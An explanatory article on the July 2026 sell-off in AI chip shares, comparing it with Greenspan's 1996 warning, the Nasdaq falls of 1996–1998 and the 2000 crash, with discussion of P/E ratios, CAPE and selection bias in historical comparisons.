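# Comparisons with 1996, 1998 and 2000 during the July 2026 fall in AI shares

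## The fall in AI shares in July 2026

In July 2026 shares in companies that make artificial intelligence (AI) chips lost about a fifth of their value, after doubling in the first half of the year. The fall intensified the debate over whether AI had produced a bubble, meaning a rise in prices beyond what later profits can justify, sustained by the expectation of further rises. Analysts on both sides drew comparisons with the boom of the 1990s, in which shares in internet, telecoms and computer companies rose for years before collapsing. They likened 2026 to 1996, 1998 or 2000, and each comparison implies a very different future for AI shares.

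### Indexes, price-earnings ratios and corrections

A share index is a number that tracks the combined price of a list of shares. The July fall centred on the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, or SOX, which covers 30 large chipmakers. Nasdaq, the exchange company that runs the SOX, limits the weight of its biggest members, so the index can fall sharply in a month when Nvidia, the most valuable of them, rises. Two broader indexes also lean towards technology. The Nasdaq Composite covers all shares on the Nasdaq exchange, and the Nasdaq 100 covers its 100 largest non-financial companies. The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, is the usual measure of the American market as a whole. The older Dow Jones Industrial Average covers only 30 companies.

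Investors judge whether a share is cheap or expensive by its price-earnings ratio (P/E), the share price divided by yearly earnings per share. The same share can look cheap or very expensive, depending on which profits the buyer expects to last. Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips, earned $25.11 a share in the quarter to May 2026, up from $1.91 a year before, according to Axios' *Semiconductor stocks just had their best quarter ever* (2026). Its shares closed at $904 on 15 July, according to Briefing.com's *Mega-cap tech lifts market despite semiconductor weakness* (2026). At that price, the P/E would be 9 if Micron repeated its latest quarter for a year, earning about $100 a share, but 118 if its quarterly earnings fell back to $1.91 a share for a year.

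Analysts often use forecast earnings to calculate a "forward" P/E. Hou Xintong (2026), in *费城半导体指数飙升81%*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, put the forward P/E of the SOX at about 26 at the end of June, against a ten-year average of 19. Intel's was about 100 and Nvidia's only 18. Four weeks later Ohsung Kwon, a strategist at the bank Wells Fargo, put chip shares at nearly 19 times forward earnings, according to Roytburg (2026) in *‘A lot of panic around the AI investment’*.

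Investors call a fall of at least 10% from a recent high a correction, and a fall of 20% a bear market. These thresholds are conventions, and an index crossing one does not in itself change anything at a company. Whether an index has crossed one can depend on whether the high is a closing price or the highest price reached during a day.

### From the June record to the end of July

The SOX gained 87.8% between April and June, which Axios described as its best quarter in records going back to 1994, including the dot-com years. The index lost about 10% on 5 June, judging by Nasdaq's daily figures for a version of the SOX that doubles each day's move, but it recovered and reached its record high on 22 June.

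On 1 July Bloomberg reported that Meta, the owner of Facebook, planned to sell spare AI computing power to other companies. Meta was one of the biggest buyers of that power, and some investors took the plan to mean that it had bought too much. Meta's shares rose by more than 10% during the day, while shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power and have Meta as a customer, fell by 10.8% and 12.4%, according to The News International's *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power* (2026). The SOX lost 6.3%. Reports that the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix was slowing an expansion of production added to the selling, according to The Next Web's *The AI chip trade cracked this week* (2026).

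The index fell another 5.4% the next day, 2 July, bringing the loss over two sessions to a little more than 11%. Reuters gave the 5.4% figure in a report that The Straits Times published as *Dow jumps to record closing high after soft US jobs data* (2026). Some accounts give a larger figure, such as the 6.7% in Emerging Europe's *Memory loss*, which calls it the worst day since markets steadied after the pandemic, but the fall on 5 June was worse. The Dow closed at a record the same day, 2 July. Analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis rejected the reading of Meta's plan that had set off the selling, and expected Meta's purchases of computing power to speed up, according to *AI computing stock panic over Meta cloud rumour 'erroneous', analysts say* (Cao, 2026).

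AI shares kept falling through the middle of the month despite good company results. The SOX fell 5.1% on 7 July. Samsung, the South Korean electronics group, reported operating profit up more than 1,800% from a year earlier, but its shares closed nearly 7% lower. On 16 July Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips for Nvidia and many others, beat forecasts and raised its spending plans, but its shares fell by more than 3%, according to Emerging Europe. The same day the KOSPI, South Korea's main share index, dropped 6.4%. By 20 July a fund that tracks American-listed chip shares had fallen 20% since 22 June.

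The worst stretch came in the last full week of July. On 28 July the KOSPI closed nearly 11% down, and the SOX fell by as much as 6% during the day in its fourth losing session in a row. The Nasdaq 100 fell more than 10% below its record close of 2 June during trading, which led Torres (2026) to report a correction in *Nasdaq Slips into Correction Territory as Chip Selloff Worsens*. It then recovered slightly to close 9.5% below the record, according to Axios' *Investors cool on red-hot chip stocks*, just short of a correction by closing prices.

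Technology shares fell again on 29 July. That evening Microsoft reported record revenue from its cloud business, which rents out computing over the internet, and on 30 July its shares rose more than 15%. The Nasdaq Composite gained 2.8%, even though Meta fell 8% after disappointing profits, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks advance as tech shares rebound* (2026). The SOX recovered 8.3% over the last two sessions of July.

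### How large the fall was

Even with that rebound, the SOX lost 21% in July, its worst month since October 2008, and its members lost $2.2 trillion in market value (Vlastelica, 2026, *Wall Street’s favorite bet comes undone as chips whipsaw market*). The index ended the month 23% below its June record, and must have been about 29% below it at the close on 29 July, before the rebound. It also swung unusually widely, closing at least 4% up or down on nearly half of July's trading days.

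Shares in memory makers and the year's other big winners fell the most. Sandisk, which makes flash memory, lost almost half its value in a month after rising 858% in six months. Micron fell 29%, and Intel fell 35%, its biggest monthly drop since September 2000. The fall also hurt investors who had borrowed to buy such shares. One of them, the hedge fund Situational Awareness, had to sell billions of dollars of stock to satisfy its lenders.

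South Korean shares fell even further, with the KOSPI losing 34% in the 25 trading days to 28 July. Samsung and SK Hynix had recently made up nearly half of the Korean market's value, so a slump in these two memory makers was enough to pull down the whole index. Axios' *Investors blink on the AI trade* (2026), published when the KOSPI was already in a bear market, noted that the American market is much less concentrated.

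This was therefore a fall in one group of shares, with little sign of a general crash. Nvidia and Broadcom, the two chip designers that had led earlier phases of the boom, ended July higher than they began it. The S&P 500 closed at 7,483 on 2 July and at 7,438 on 30 July, a loss of 0.6%. On 28 July, as chip shares fell around the world, the Dow rose 1% and most American shares went up, according to the news report *Wall Street's flip from AI to less-loved stocks accelerates* (2026). Investors were mostly moving money from chipmakers into other companies rather than leaving the stock market.

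How bad the month looks also depends on where one starts counting. Axios gave both sets of figures on 20 July, using the iShares Semiconductor ETF, a fund that holds 30 chip shares:

| | Since the start of 2026 | Since 22 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| iShares Semiconductor ETF | +66% | −20% |
| Micron | +169% | about −30% |
| Intel | +141% | about −33% |

Someone who bought in January was still far ahead, while a buyer at the peak had lost a fifth of the money. The result is similar for the SOX over the whole month, since an index that starts the year at 100, doubles by June and then loses 21% stands near 160. Nvidia's shares rose over July but ended the month below their level of 22 June, so the choice of start date determines whether they show a gain or a loss.

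The SOX fell about 20% between early June and 28 July, far more than the 4.5% that Axios reported for the period from 2 June. Nasdaq's *PHLX Semiconductor* page puts the index at 12,658 on 9 June, and the daily changes before that date put it near 13,900 on 3 June, only a few per cent below the record it reached about three weeks later. Axios's figure therefore exaggerates how much the loss depends on whether it is measured from early June or from the record.

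### The causes that commentators named

Doubts about AI spending came up most often. Much of the chipmakers' revenue comes from hyperscalers, the largest operators of data centres, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Their capital spending goes mostly on data centres and chips. In the second quarter, capital spending at Alphabet, Google's parent, was $44.9 billion, more than the $39.1 billion of cash its operations generated. Alphabet also raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to as much as $205 billion, compared with the $91 billion it spent in 2025. Roytburg reported that its shares had their worst day of the year despite the largest quarterly profit in corporate history. The credit-rating agency Moody's expected the six largest hyperscalers to spend about $785 billion in 2026 and close to $1 trillion in 2027, and called the eventual return "unclear".

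Current evidence supported those who thought the selling was overdone. Contract prices for DRAM, the main type of working memory, were settling 20% to 30% higher in July, and Google and Meta had signed five-year supply contracts. Matt Bryson, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, told Roytburg that such shortages made no sense if spending was about to slow. At the end of the month Amazon and Microsoft confirmed plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars more. This is good evidence about the coming year but weaker evidence about the later years that worried the sceptics. Charles Lemonides of the investment firm Valueworks told Vlastelica that the chipmakers' profit margins were so far above historical levels that they would probably shrink.

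Investors had two worries about competition from China. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had released Kimi K3, an open model that anybody can download and run, and customers may need fewer chips if cheap models of this kind can do the work with less computing. Shares in ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese memory maker, also rose 466% on their first day of trading in Shanghai on 27 July, and investors began to ask whether memory would stay scarce. Bryson addressed only the worry about memory, saying that CXMT lacks the most advanced chip-printing machines, which export controls keep out of China, and sells mostly to Chinese makers of computers and phones.

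Commentators also pointed to oil prices and interest rates. The war between the United States and Iran had pushed up the price of oil, and Brent crude, the international benchmark, reached $90 a barrel on the weekend before 20 July. Higher oil prices add to inflation, and the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, may raise interest rates to contain it. Higher rates reduce the present value of future profits. For example, $100 due in ten years is worth about $61 today at an interest rate of 5% a year, and about $56 at 6%. Shares whose prices depend on profits far in the future should therefore fall the most.

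Oil prices and interest rates do not explain the July fall well. On 2 July, when the SOX fell 5.4%, weak jobs figures had just cut the odds of a September rate rise from 64% to 55%, according to The Straits Times. On 15 July the odds eased again and chip shares still fell. Oil dropped sharply on 27 and 28 July, two of the bad days for chipmakers. On 30 July the yield on 30-year American government bonds reached a multi-decade high near 5.24%, and technology shares soared. Oil and rates may have made investors more nervous, but the timing fits causes specific to AI better. It also fits the simpler explanation that Bruce Zaro of Granite Wealth Management gave early in the month, that people who had made a great deal of money on chip shares were selling some of them.

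### Three episodes and two kinds of comparison

The comparisons with 1996, 1998 and 2000 concerned whether the July fall had interrupted the boom or ended it. In December 1996 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, asked in a speech how one could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed share prices too high, but prices kept rising for more than three years. In 1998 Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a heavily indebted hedge fund, nearly collapsed and frightened markets around the world, until a group of banks rescued it and the boom resumed. The Nasdaq Composite peaked in March 2000 and had lost more than three-quarters of its value by October 2002.

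People who compare today's market with these years may be making either of two claims. In a timing comparison, they claim that the market is at the same point in a boom as it was in one of those years. Someone who says "this is 1996" expects years of further gains, while someone who says "this is March 2000" thinks a collapse has already begun. In a fundamentals comparison, they claim that profits, demand or financing resemble those of the 1990s. People can check this second claim against company accounts, order books and loan terms without knowing when any collapse will come.

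Judgements about timing and about fundamentals can differ. Stephen Evans of the investment firm Pave Finance was judging timing when he told Vlastelica that the cycle "still has a way to go". Lemonides judged the fundamentals, calling the surge in chip earnings unsustainable, but did not say when it would end. Warren Buffett had described the same uncertainty about timing in Berkshire Hathaway's annual shareholder letter for 2000, which Axios cited during the July fall. He compared investors to guests at Cinderella's ball who all plan to leave just before midnight, in a room where the clocks have no hands.

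## Greenspan's 1996 warning and what it says about timing

Greenspan had faced the problem of timing four years before Buffett's letter. On 5 December 1996, in an after-dinner lecture at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, he used the phrase "irrational exuberance", which became the standard name for a market whose prices are out of line with value. He did not make a forecast, though it is easy to remember the phrase as one that came true. Share prices later bore out his worry only in part and very late.

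### A question about bubbles

Most of Greenspan's dinner speech, *The Challenge of Central Banking in a Democratic Society* (1996), was history: the gold standard, the founding of the Federal Reserve (the Fed) and the inflation of the 1970s. Near the end, he turned to which prices a central bank should watch. The current prices of goods and services clearly matter, but he was less sure about the prices of shares and property, which he described as claims on future goods and services. Some of the rise in share prices seemed reasonable to him, because low inflation makes the future less uncertain and investors then pay more for each dollar of earnings.

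Then he asked, "how do we know when irrational exuberance has unduly escalated asset values", and mentioned Japan, where prices had been sinking for years after a boom. He also asked how the Fed should take such a judgement into account in its interest-rate policy, but answered neither question. He said central bankers need not worry about a collapsing bubble if it does not threaten production, jobs or stable prices, and that the crash of 1987 had done the economy little harm. But he warned against complacency about the links between markets and the economy. He did not estimate how overpriced shares were, predict when they might fall, or promise higher interest rates.

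Still, Greenspan meant the question seriously. Donald Kohn, who worked with him for 13 years, recalled that half their work was calibrating Greenspan's words for their effect on people's attitudes to market prices (Roytburg, *The man who invented the Fed’s magic trick just died*, 2026). Investors took the question as an opinion. The next morning the Dow dropped 144 points in half an hour, a little over 2%, and Tokyo had its worst day of the year (CNNfn, *Dow ends wild day down 55*, 1996). Wayne Angell, chief economist at the investment bank Bear Stearns, thought the fear of a rate rise was misplaced, because a chairman who was about to raise rates would not have needed a speech to curb the exuberance. The Dow closed only 0.9% down, and by Monday evening it was at 6,463.94, slightly higher than before the speech (CNNfn, *Stocks look bullish again*, 1996).

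### Campbell and Shiller's research

Two days before the lecture, the Fed's board held a closed meeting with nine outside experts, including the economists John Campbell of Harvard and Robert Shiller of Yale. Murray and Hiday (1996), in *Market Experts Talk, Fed Chairman Greenspan Listens*, reported that Campbell and Shiller gave a decidedly bearish presentation, that the other experts varied widely in their views, and that Greenspan said very little.

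The business magazine CFO later suggested that Shiller had deeply impressed Greenspan and so prompted the phrase "irrational exuberance". The two-day gap makes this plausible, but other accounts exist. Peter Petre, who co-wrote Greenspan's memoir, told Roytburg that the phrase came to Greenspan in the bath, where he soaked his bad back at dawn. Abrams (2026), in *Irrational exuberance*, traced a forerunner to 1959, when Greenspan, then 33, told *Fortune* that he had "over-exuberance" on his mind.

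Campbell and Shiller's favoured measure of share prices is now known as CAPE, the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio. It divides the price of an index by the average of its last ten years' earnings:

CAPE = P ÷ [(E₁ + E₂ + … + E₁₀) ÷ 10]

Here P is today's price and E₁ to E₁₀ are the earnings per share of each of the last ten years, all adjusted for inflation. Averaging matters because profits swing much more than companies' long-run earning power. If an index stands at 4,000 and its companies earned 100 a year for nine years and then 200 in the tenth, its ordinary P/E is 20 but its CAPE is about 36. CAPE is the better guide if the jump in profits is temporary, as in an earnings bubble, and the ordinary P/E is better if it lasts.

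*Valuation Ratios and the Long-Run Stock Market Outlook* (Campbell and Shiller, 2001) reports that the American market's CAPE has averaged 16 since the late nineteenth century. The highest reading before the 1990s was 28.0, in 1929. In January 2000 the CAPE was 44.9.

Their case for pessimism starts from the logic that if a ratio of price to earnings or dividends keeps returning to its average, either the price or profits must change after an extreme reading. Many economists hold that changes in share prices are unpredictable. If they are right, it is profits that must change, and a high price is a good forecast of growth to come.

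Campbell and Shiller checked this against American data going back to 1872, starting with the ratio of yearly dividends to price, which is low when shares are expensive. They found that expensive markets had returned to normal because prices fell. The ratio had crossed its average 29 times. Its level at the start of each period explained 63% of the variation in how far prices moved before the next crossing, but only 0.25% of the variation in dividends.

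A stretch could last anywhere from one year to twenty, which is a problem for investors. When Campbell and Shiller fixed the period in advance, most of the forecasting power disappeared. The dividend ratio explained less than 1% of the variation in share prices over the following year and 9% over the following ten. CAPE explained 30% over ten years. The 30% figure is less certain than almost 130 years of data might suggest, because they contain only about twelve separate ten-year periods. In Britain, Canada and Australia, prices behaved much as they did in America, but in France, Germany and Italy, high share prices tended to come before faster dividend growth, as the optimists' theory predicts.

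### Share prices after the speech

On the day of the lecture, the Nasdaq Composite closed at 1,300.12 and the S&P 500 at 744.38, both calculated from CNNfn's figures for the next day. The Nasdaq's peak and low come from AP (2013). The S&P 500's peak comes from Crossing Wall Street's *Recent March Turning Points*, and its level on the day of the Nasdaq's low comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Market Highlights (and Lows) in 2002*.

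| | 5 December 1996 | Peak in March 2000 | 9 October 2002 | Speech to peak | Speech to low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | 1,300.12 | 5,048.62 | 1,114.11 | +288% | −14% |
| S&P 500 | 744.38 | 1,527.46 | 776.76 | +105% | +4% |

The Nasdaq nearly quadrupled in the three years and three months after Greenspan's speech, then fell so far that somebody who had bought technology shares on the day of the speech and held them was down 14% at the bottom. His warning eventually proved right for the Nasdaq but not for the S&P 500, which doubled and then crashed, but at its lowest was still 4% above its level on the day of the speech.

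The S&P 500 did eventually fall lower, closing at about 735 on 27 February 2009, as Calculated Risk (2009) noted at the time in *Party Like It's ... 1996*. But this was more than twelve years after the speech, during a banking crisis that grew out of housing loans. It would be generous to count it as a successful prediction by a 1996 remark about share prices.

Index levels also leave out what a seller could have earned elsewhere. Long-term American government bonds yielded 6.51% on the day after the speech, so a seller who moved into them would have collected interest worth about 38% of the original sum by October 2002. A holder of the S&P 500 had the 4% gain and perhaps 12% in dividends. The seller therefore came out ahead, even though the S&P 500 never fell below its starting point. This holds only if the comparison ends near the bottom of the crash.

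Campbell and Shiller emphasised a ten-year horizon, and over ten years the pessimists of 1996 were wrong. In December 2006 the S&P 500 stood near 1,410, about 90% above its level on the day of Greenspan's speech, or roughly 50% after inflation. CAPE was about 27, almost exactly where it had been in 1996, so valuations had not yet returned to normal. Campbell and Shiller's renewed warning at the start of 2001, when valuations were still near the record, proved much more accurate. Before inflation, the index was more than a fifth lower in January 2010 than in January 2000.

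### The argument for selling

The bearish use of Greenspan's phrase in 2026 comes down to a short argument:

1. Share prices are high by historical measures.
2. High prices have led to poor returns.
3. Therefore investors should sell now.

The first premise is sound, since CAPE stood at about 41 in mid-2026, against about 28 when Greenspan spoke and 44 in December 1999. On this measure, the American market was far more expensive than in 1996 and not much cheaper than at the height of the dot-com boom. Optimists who liken 2026 to 1996 therefore need to base the comparison on something else, such as the strength of profits.

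The second premise is true on average, over long periods, in American data. Its weakness is that CAPE has been above its average of 16 for almost the whole time since the early 1990s. An investor who waited for it to fall to that level before buying would have had one good chance in more than thirty years, in the winter of 2008–09. The normal level may have risen.

Campbell and Shiller took several such arguments seriously in 2001. One was that accounting rules treat spending on software, research or winning customers as a cost rather than an investment, and so understate the profits of modern companies. They cited an estimate that correcting for this would raise corporate earnings by 27%. A correction of that size would have lowered the reading of 44.9 to about 35, still more than twice the average. It would lower the reading of 41 to about 32.

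CAPE could also fall from 41 to 16 with share prices unchanged if average earnings rose to a little over two and a half times their present level. Earnings growth has rarely brought CAPE down this way in the past. Someone who thinks AI will be different is making a claim about future profits, which CAPE can't confirm or refute because it uses only past earnings.

The argument fails at its last step, because a tendency over ten years does not show what to do this month. "Sell now" follows only if prices will fall soon enough to make up for the gains the seller misses, and Campbell and Shiller's work does not show this, as they acknowledged. When they published their update, well after the peak, inflation-adjusted share prices were still 80% above their level at the December 1996 meeting. A seller also has to buy back at some point. Anyone who sold the Nasdaq on the day of the speech could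 have bought back at a lower price only in 2002 and early 2003, when most people did not want to own technology shares, or possibly during the worst of 1997's dips.

Investors who sold the S&P 500 at its speech-day level had even less opportunity to buy back at a lower price. The index also fell below that level in 1997, but its low of 737.01, according to Calculated Risk, was only 1% lower. It next fell below its speech-day level in the crisis of 2009.

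A milder conclusion does follow from the premises, which is that investors should expect less from shares over the coming decade and perhaps own fewer of them. David Shulman, a strategist at the investment bank Salomon Brothers and another of the nine experts, gave similar advice in 1996. Murray and Hiday reported that he had told clients to cut their shareholdings from 50% of their money to 45%. Anyone who followed that advice would have missed only a small part of the boom.

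By June 1999, Greenspan had come to think that bubbles are "generally perceptible only after the fact," as quoted by Kaul (2026) in *What SpaceX's IPO Tells Us About the AI Bubble*. He argued that identifying one in advance means judging that hundreds of thousands of informed investors are wrong. The Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, nine months after he said this.

### Why the phrase returned in June 2026

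Greenspan died on Monday 22 June 2026, aged 100, the same day the SOX reached its record. In their obituary, *Former Federal Reserve Chairman Alan Greenspan dies at 100*, Wiseman and Rugaber (2026) recalled how his phrase "irrational exuberance" had shaken markets in 1996. Other writers soon applied the phrase to AI. On 23 June, Roytburg wrote that he had died just as another rout over "irrational exuberance" was beginning. Abrams also applied it to AI on 28 June, and quoted Jamie Dimon, head of the bank JPMorgan, who had said in early June that there was "a lot of exuberance out there".

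All of these date from June, before the July selling began. The phrase "irrational exuberance" was in the news because Greenspan had died, and the coincidence with the record high is not evidence that the market had reached a turning point.

Two examples from July are looser. On 14 July the Fed's new chairman, Warsh (2026), paid tribute to Greenspan in testimony to Congress as one of the large figures in the institution's history, in a remark unrelated to share prices. On 16 July the blog Naked Capitalism published *Déjà Vu All Over Again! Are Stock Markets Repeating Dot.com Mistakes?*, an essay by the former banker Satyajit Das (2026) that had appeared in a shorter form in an Indian newspaper on 10 July. Das compared the present with the approach to the crash of 2000, citing the stock-market flotation of SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns an AI business, and the flotations that AI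 companies were planning. He added that even survivors of the dot-com crash, such as Amazon and Microsoft, took years to recover.

In her introduction, Yves Smith, who runs the blog, took Das to have shown that AI shares were more overvalued than those of the late 1990s, and she was puzzled that the excitement was missing. In the dot-com years, people had left secure jobs to join start-ups, and taxi drivers had talked up their internet shares to her.

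The claim about valuations is too strong for the market as a whole, since a CAPE of 41 is a little below the record. The point about mood is more interesting, but it is hard to infer a date from it. Abrams noted that nobody was yet talking about a "dot-com bubble" in December 1996, so a market without a mania looks more like 1996 than 2000. But talk of an AI bubble was widespread in 2026, and buyers were enthusiastic enough to nearly double the SOX in three months.

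### Greenspan, Warsh and productivity

Greenspan was also cited in 2026 for his bet in the 1990s that computers and the internet were letting the economy grow faster than official projections. Most economists disagreed, including Alan Blinder, who had been his vice chair at the Fed. Greenspan kept interest rates lower than their view implied, and inflation stayed under control through one of the strongest expansions of the modern era.

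The reasoning depends on productivity, the amount people produce in an hour of work. If wages rise by 4% a year and productivity rises by 1%, the labour cost of each product goes up by about 3%, and companies will try to pass that on in higher prices. If productivity rises by 3% instead, the cost goes up by only about 1%. A central bank that expects the faster productivity growth can let the economy grow faster without raising rates.

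Kevin Warsh, who became Fed chairman in 2026, has reasoned in much the same way that AI will raise productivity and hold down inflation, and so leave room for lower rates. Blinder told Roytburg that the moment had "some eerie parallels" with the 1990s and that he hoped it would not end the same way.

A boom can outlast a warning if the Fed doesn't follow it with action. Greenspan raised the alarm about share prices in 1996 but, by Roytburg's account, never again tried to restrain them. If Warsh made the same bet, AI shares might have years to run, but the Fed had not made it by the July fall. At Warsh's first meeting in June, the committee voted unanimously to keep its main rate at 3.5% to 3.75% (Gargano, *In His First Meeting as Federal Reserve Chairman*, 2026). Many of his colleagues expected to have to raise rates at least once before the end of the year (Bloomberg, *Fed’s Warsh Signals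 Revamp, But Offers Little Substance on Rates*, 2026).

Even a correct forecast of productivity growth would not make AI shares good value. Greenspan was right about the economy of the 1990s, and the Nasdaq still crashed. Campbell and Shiller found that CAPE had virtually no power to predict productivity growth over the following ten years, so high share prices in the past did not show that investors had foreseen such growth. They also noted that the gains from higher productivity may go to workers or the founders of new companies rather than to shareholders in existing ones.

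## Market falls that the 1990s boom survived

The Nasdaq Composite nearly quadrupled between Greenspan's speech and its peak in March 2000, but it had some steep falls along the way. Bulls often cited those falls in July 2026. The index had lost a quarter of its value in 1998 and still gone on to new records, so they argued that a terrible month for chipmakers did not have to mean the AI boom was over.

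Two analysts at China International Capital Corporation (CICC), a Chinese investment bank, gave the fullest version of this argument on 27 July. In *中金：科网泡沫破裂前跌过几次？* ("How many times did shares fall before the internet bubble burst?"), 刘 and 郝 identified four large falls in the Nasdaq between 1995 and the peak. Each began when bad news from part of the industry or the wider economy unsettled investors after a fast rise had made shares expensive. The analysts saw a similar mixture in 2026: crowded buying, much of it with borrowed money in South Korea, along with higher oil prices, fear of interest rate rises and new doubts about AI spending.

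### How much of each fall came from earnings

The price of an index equals its P/E multiplied by its earnings per share. A fall in price therefore has two parts, a change in what investors pay for each dollar of earnings and a change in the earnings themselves. Between 20 May and 29 July 1996 the Nasdaq's P/E shrank by 12.2% and its earnings by 2.7%, leaving 87.8% of the first and 97.3% of the second:

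0.878 × 0.973 = 0.854

The index fell 14.6%, to 85.4% of its earlier value. The table gives the same split for all four falls, using figures from 刘 and 郝. The final P/E for 1998 is calculated from their other numbers.

| Fall in the Nasdaq Composite | Length in days | Fall in price | P/E, start to end | Change in P/E | Change in earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 1996 | 70 | 14.6% | 26.2 to 23.0 | −12.2% | −2.7% |
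| January to April 1997 | 89 | 13.3% | 27.4 to 23.7 | −13.5% | +0.3% |
| October 1997 to January 1998 | 94 | 13.9% | 31.3 to 26.0 | −16.9% | +3.7% |
| July to October 1998 | 81 | 25.9% | 33.7 to 24.9 | −26.1% | +0.3% |

Prices fell because investors became less willing to pay for profits. Earnings barely changed, and prices recovered once sentiment improved. This is the study's most useful finding for the bulls, because AI companies were also reporting excellent profits while their shares fell in July 2026.

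Companies report results every three months, so a window of 70 to 94 days includes only about one round of them. The opening months of a lasting bust could easily show the same pattern, with the P/E falling first and earnings following later. The split between P/E and earnings describes how these four falls happened, but an investor in the middle of one could not have used it to tell whether profits were about to drop.

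The study describes the four falls as averaging 15% to 30% and lasting two to three quarters, but measured by its own dates, they averaged 17% over about 12 weeks.

The 1998 fall was deeper than the table shows. The CICC figure runs to 9 October, but the Nasdaq had closed lower on 8 October, when the loss was about 30%. Measured by intraday prices, the fall was 34%, from a July high of 2,028.18 to an October low of 1,343.87, according to StatMuse's *nasdaq monthly close for 1998*. The same data include an 11% drop between April and June 1998, which meets the usual definition of a correction but is not among the four falls. 刘 and 郝 wrote of "at least" four, and a lower threshold would yield more.

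Compared with the falls in the table, July 2026 was mild for technology shares in general but severe for chipmakers. On 28 July the Nasdaq 100 closed 9.5% below its record, a smaller loss than any of the four from the 1990s, while the SOX was down about 29% at its worst close. The 1990s figures are for the broad index, so they can't show whether a 29% loss in chip shares was normal for a boom.

### Memory chips in 1996

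The 1996 fall is the closest match to July 2026 in subject, because it also centred on memory chips. By mid-1996, American chipmaking capacity was growing by about 70% a year. Much of the new supply was DRAM, which is so standardised that buyers choose largely on price. 刘 and 郝 report that DRAM prices fell by 62% between January and June. Chip machinery makers' ratio of new orders to deliveries weakened from March and dropped below 1 in May, meaning that new orders no longer kept up with deliveries. Profits at companies that depended on DRAM grew more slowly in the first quarter and shrank in the second.

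Share prices were vulnerable to bad news. Yahoo, Excite and other internet companies had listed their shares that spring amid investor enthusiasm, and the Nasdaq's P/E in May was higher than on almost any day of the previous three years. Rising interest rates also put pressure on shares. The yield on ten-year American government bonds had climbed from 5.6% at the end of 1995 to 6.8%.

Shares began to recover in late July, as companies reported their second-quarter results. Large technology companies with no DRAM business had increased their profits by 46%, which persuaded investors that the damage was limited to memory. The study also credits the Fed's decision not to raise rates in September, when investors had expected an increase. That decision came well after the low of 29 July, so it can help explain why the rally lasted but not why it began.

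DRAM prices did not recover with the Nasdaq. They fell 84% over the whole of 1996, according to 刘 and 郝. If that figure and the 62% for the first half are on the same basis, prices fell a further 58% in the second half, while the index was rising.

A repeat of 1996 could leave the AI boom intact and still cost shareholders in memory companies a great deal, which matters for anyone who used 1996 to defend memory shares in 2026. In the bulls' favour, contract prices for DRAM were still rising in July 2026, so investors were selling on the fear of a glut, whereas in 1996 the glut had arrived. But a glut would mean that Micron's shares, which looked cheap on its latest profits, had in fact been expensive. Memory companies had also become much more important to investors. In late June, Prof G Media's *H1 2026* (2026), a newsletter on markets, ranked Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix as the world's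 10th, 13th and 14th most valuable listed companies.

### Network cards, Asia and Russia

The next fall began on 22 January 1997, seven weeks after Greenspan's speech. The Fed had left rates unchanged in December, investors had concluded Greenspan's warning would have no consequences, and the Nasdaq's P/E had climbed to 27.4. Then Intel cut prices by 40% on some of its network cards, which connect computers to one another. The market leader, 3Com, warned that its profits would suffer. 3Com's shares fell about 27% on 10 February, according to 虎嗅网's *互联网泡沫前，纳指四次大跌都涨回来了* (2026), an essay of 7 August on a Chinese business site.

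Cisco also sold network equipment, but its products were less standardised and its customers found it harder to switch, so its profits held steady. Investors stopped treating network equipment as one business. By late April five leading technology companies had reported that their combined profit growth had risen from 38% to 60%, and the market recovered.

In October 1997 a currency crisis that had started in Thailand in July reached Hong Kong, where shares lost nearly 30% in a month. American technology companies were exposed because the Asia-Pacific region bought between 40% and 50% of the world's chips and provided 16% of Cisco's revenue. Analysts cut their forecast for technology profit growth from 21% to 10%. Share prices began to recover in January 1998, after international lenders had supported South Korea and Indonesia, and when results from Intel, Microsoft and Cisco beat the lowered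 forecasts.

The last of the four falls was the most dangerous. By July 1998 investors believed that the worst of the Asian crisis was over, and the Nasdaq's P/E had reached 33.7. But second-quarter results showed that profit growth at the same five leading companies had fallen to 3.8%. In August Russia defaulted on its debts, and the losses that followed at LTCM threatened the financial system until banks rescued the fund and the Fed cut rates. The earlier recoveries had not needed outside help on this scale.

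The essay of 7 August described July 2026 as a blend of these episodes. It compared the fear of an oversupply of memory chips with 1996, and the closer scrutiny of what Alphabet and others were getting for their spending with the 3Com scare of 1997. It likened the retreat from risky positions to 1998, though without an accident on the scale of LTCM. This is more careful than naming a single year, but it is harder to test because a blend of three episodes fits almost any fall in technology shares.

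### Falls chosen because they ended well

The four falls are listed because the market recovered from them, so the list excludes the one that began in March 2000. For its first few weeks, that fall also looked like a buying opportunity. An investor who expected another recovery and bought when the Nasdaq was at about 4,544, 10% below its peak, would have lost 75% by October 2002.

The same selection affects other reassuring averages from 2026. *不以物喜，不以己悲*, by 刘 of the broker GF Securities (a namesake of one of the CICC analysts), reviewed 35 setbacks in the leading groups of Chinese shares since 2012. A typical setback lasted about 21 trading days and took prices down by about 19%, but only if the industry's growth had not ended, which is the point in question. *堪比互联网泡沫破灭和金融危机！美国科技股市盈率暴跌42%，转折点是否临近* (樊, 2026) reported that in November strategists at the American bank Truist had counted six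 falls of more than 10% in technology shares during the current bull market, followed by rebounds averaging 47%. Rebounds were bound to follow the falls in this count, because a bull market that is still running has by definition recovered from its earlier falls.

The problem is worse for individual companies. On 31 July, 华尔街见闻's *互联网泡沫破裂前，思科两次暴跌40%，最后又涨了5倍* reported strategist Tom Lee's observation that Cisco's shares fell by 40% in 1997 and again in 1998, and that people wrongly called the top both times. Cisco later rose fivefold from its 1998 high, but investors in 1997 could not be sure that it would do better than 3Com.

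The history shows only that a technology boom can survive a fall of 15% or 25%, so bears could not conclude from the size of the July fall alone that the boom had ended. Bulls who argued that the boom would probably continue needed evidence that the causes of the fall were more like those of 1996 to 1998 than those of 2000.

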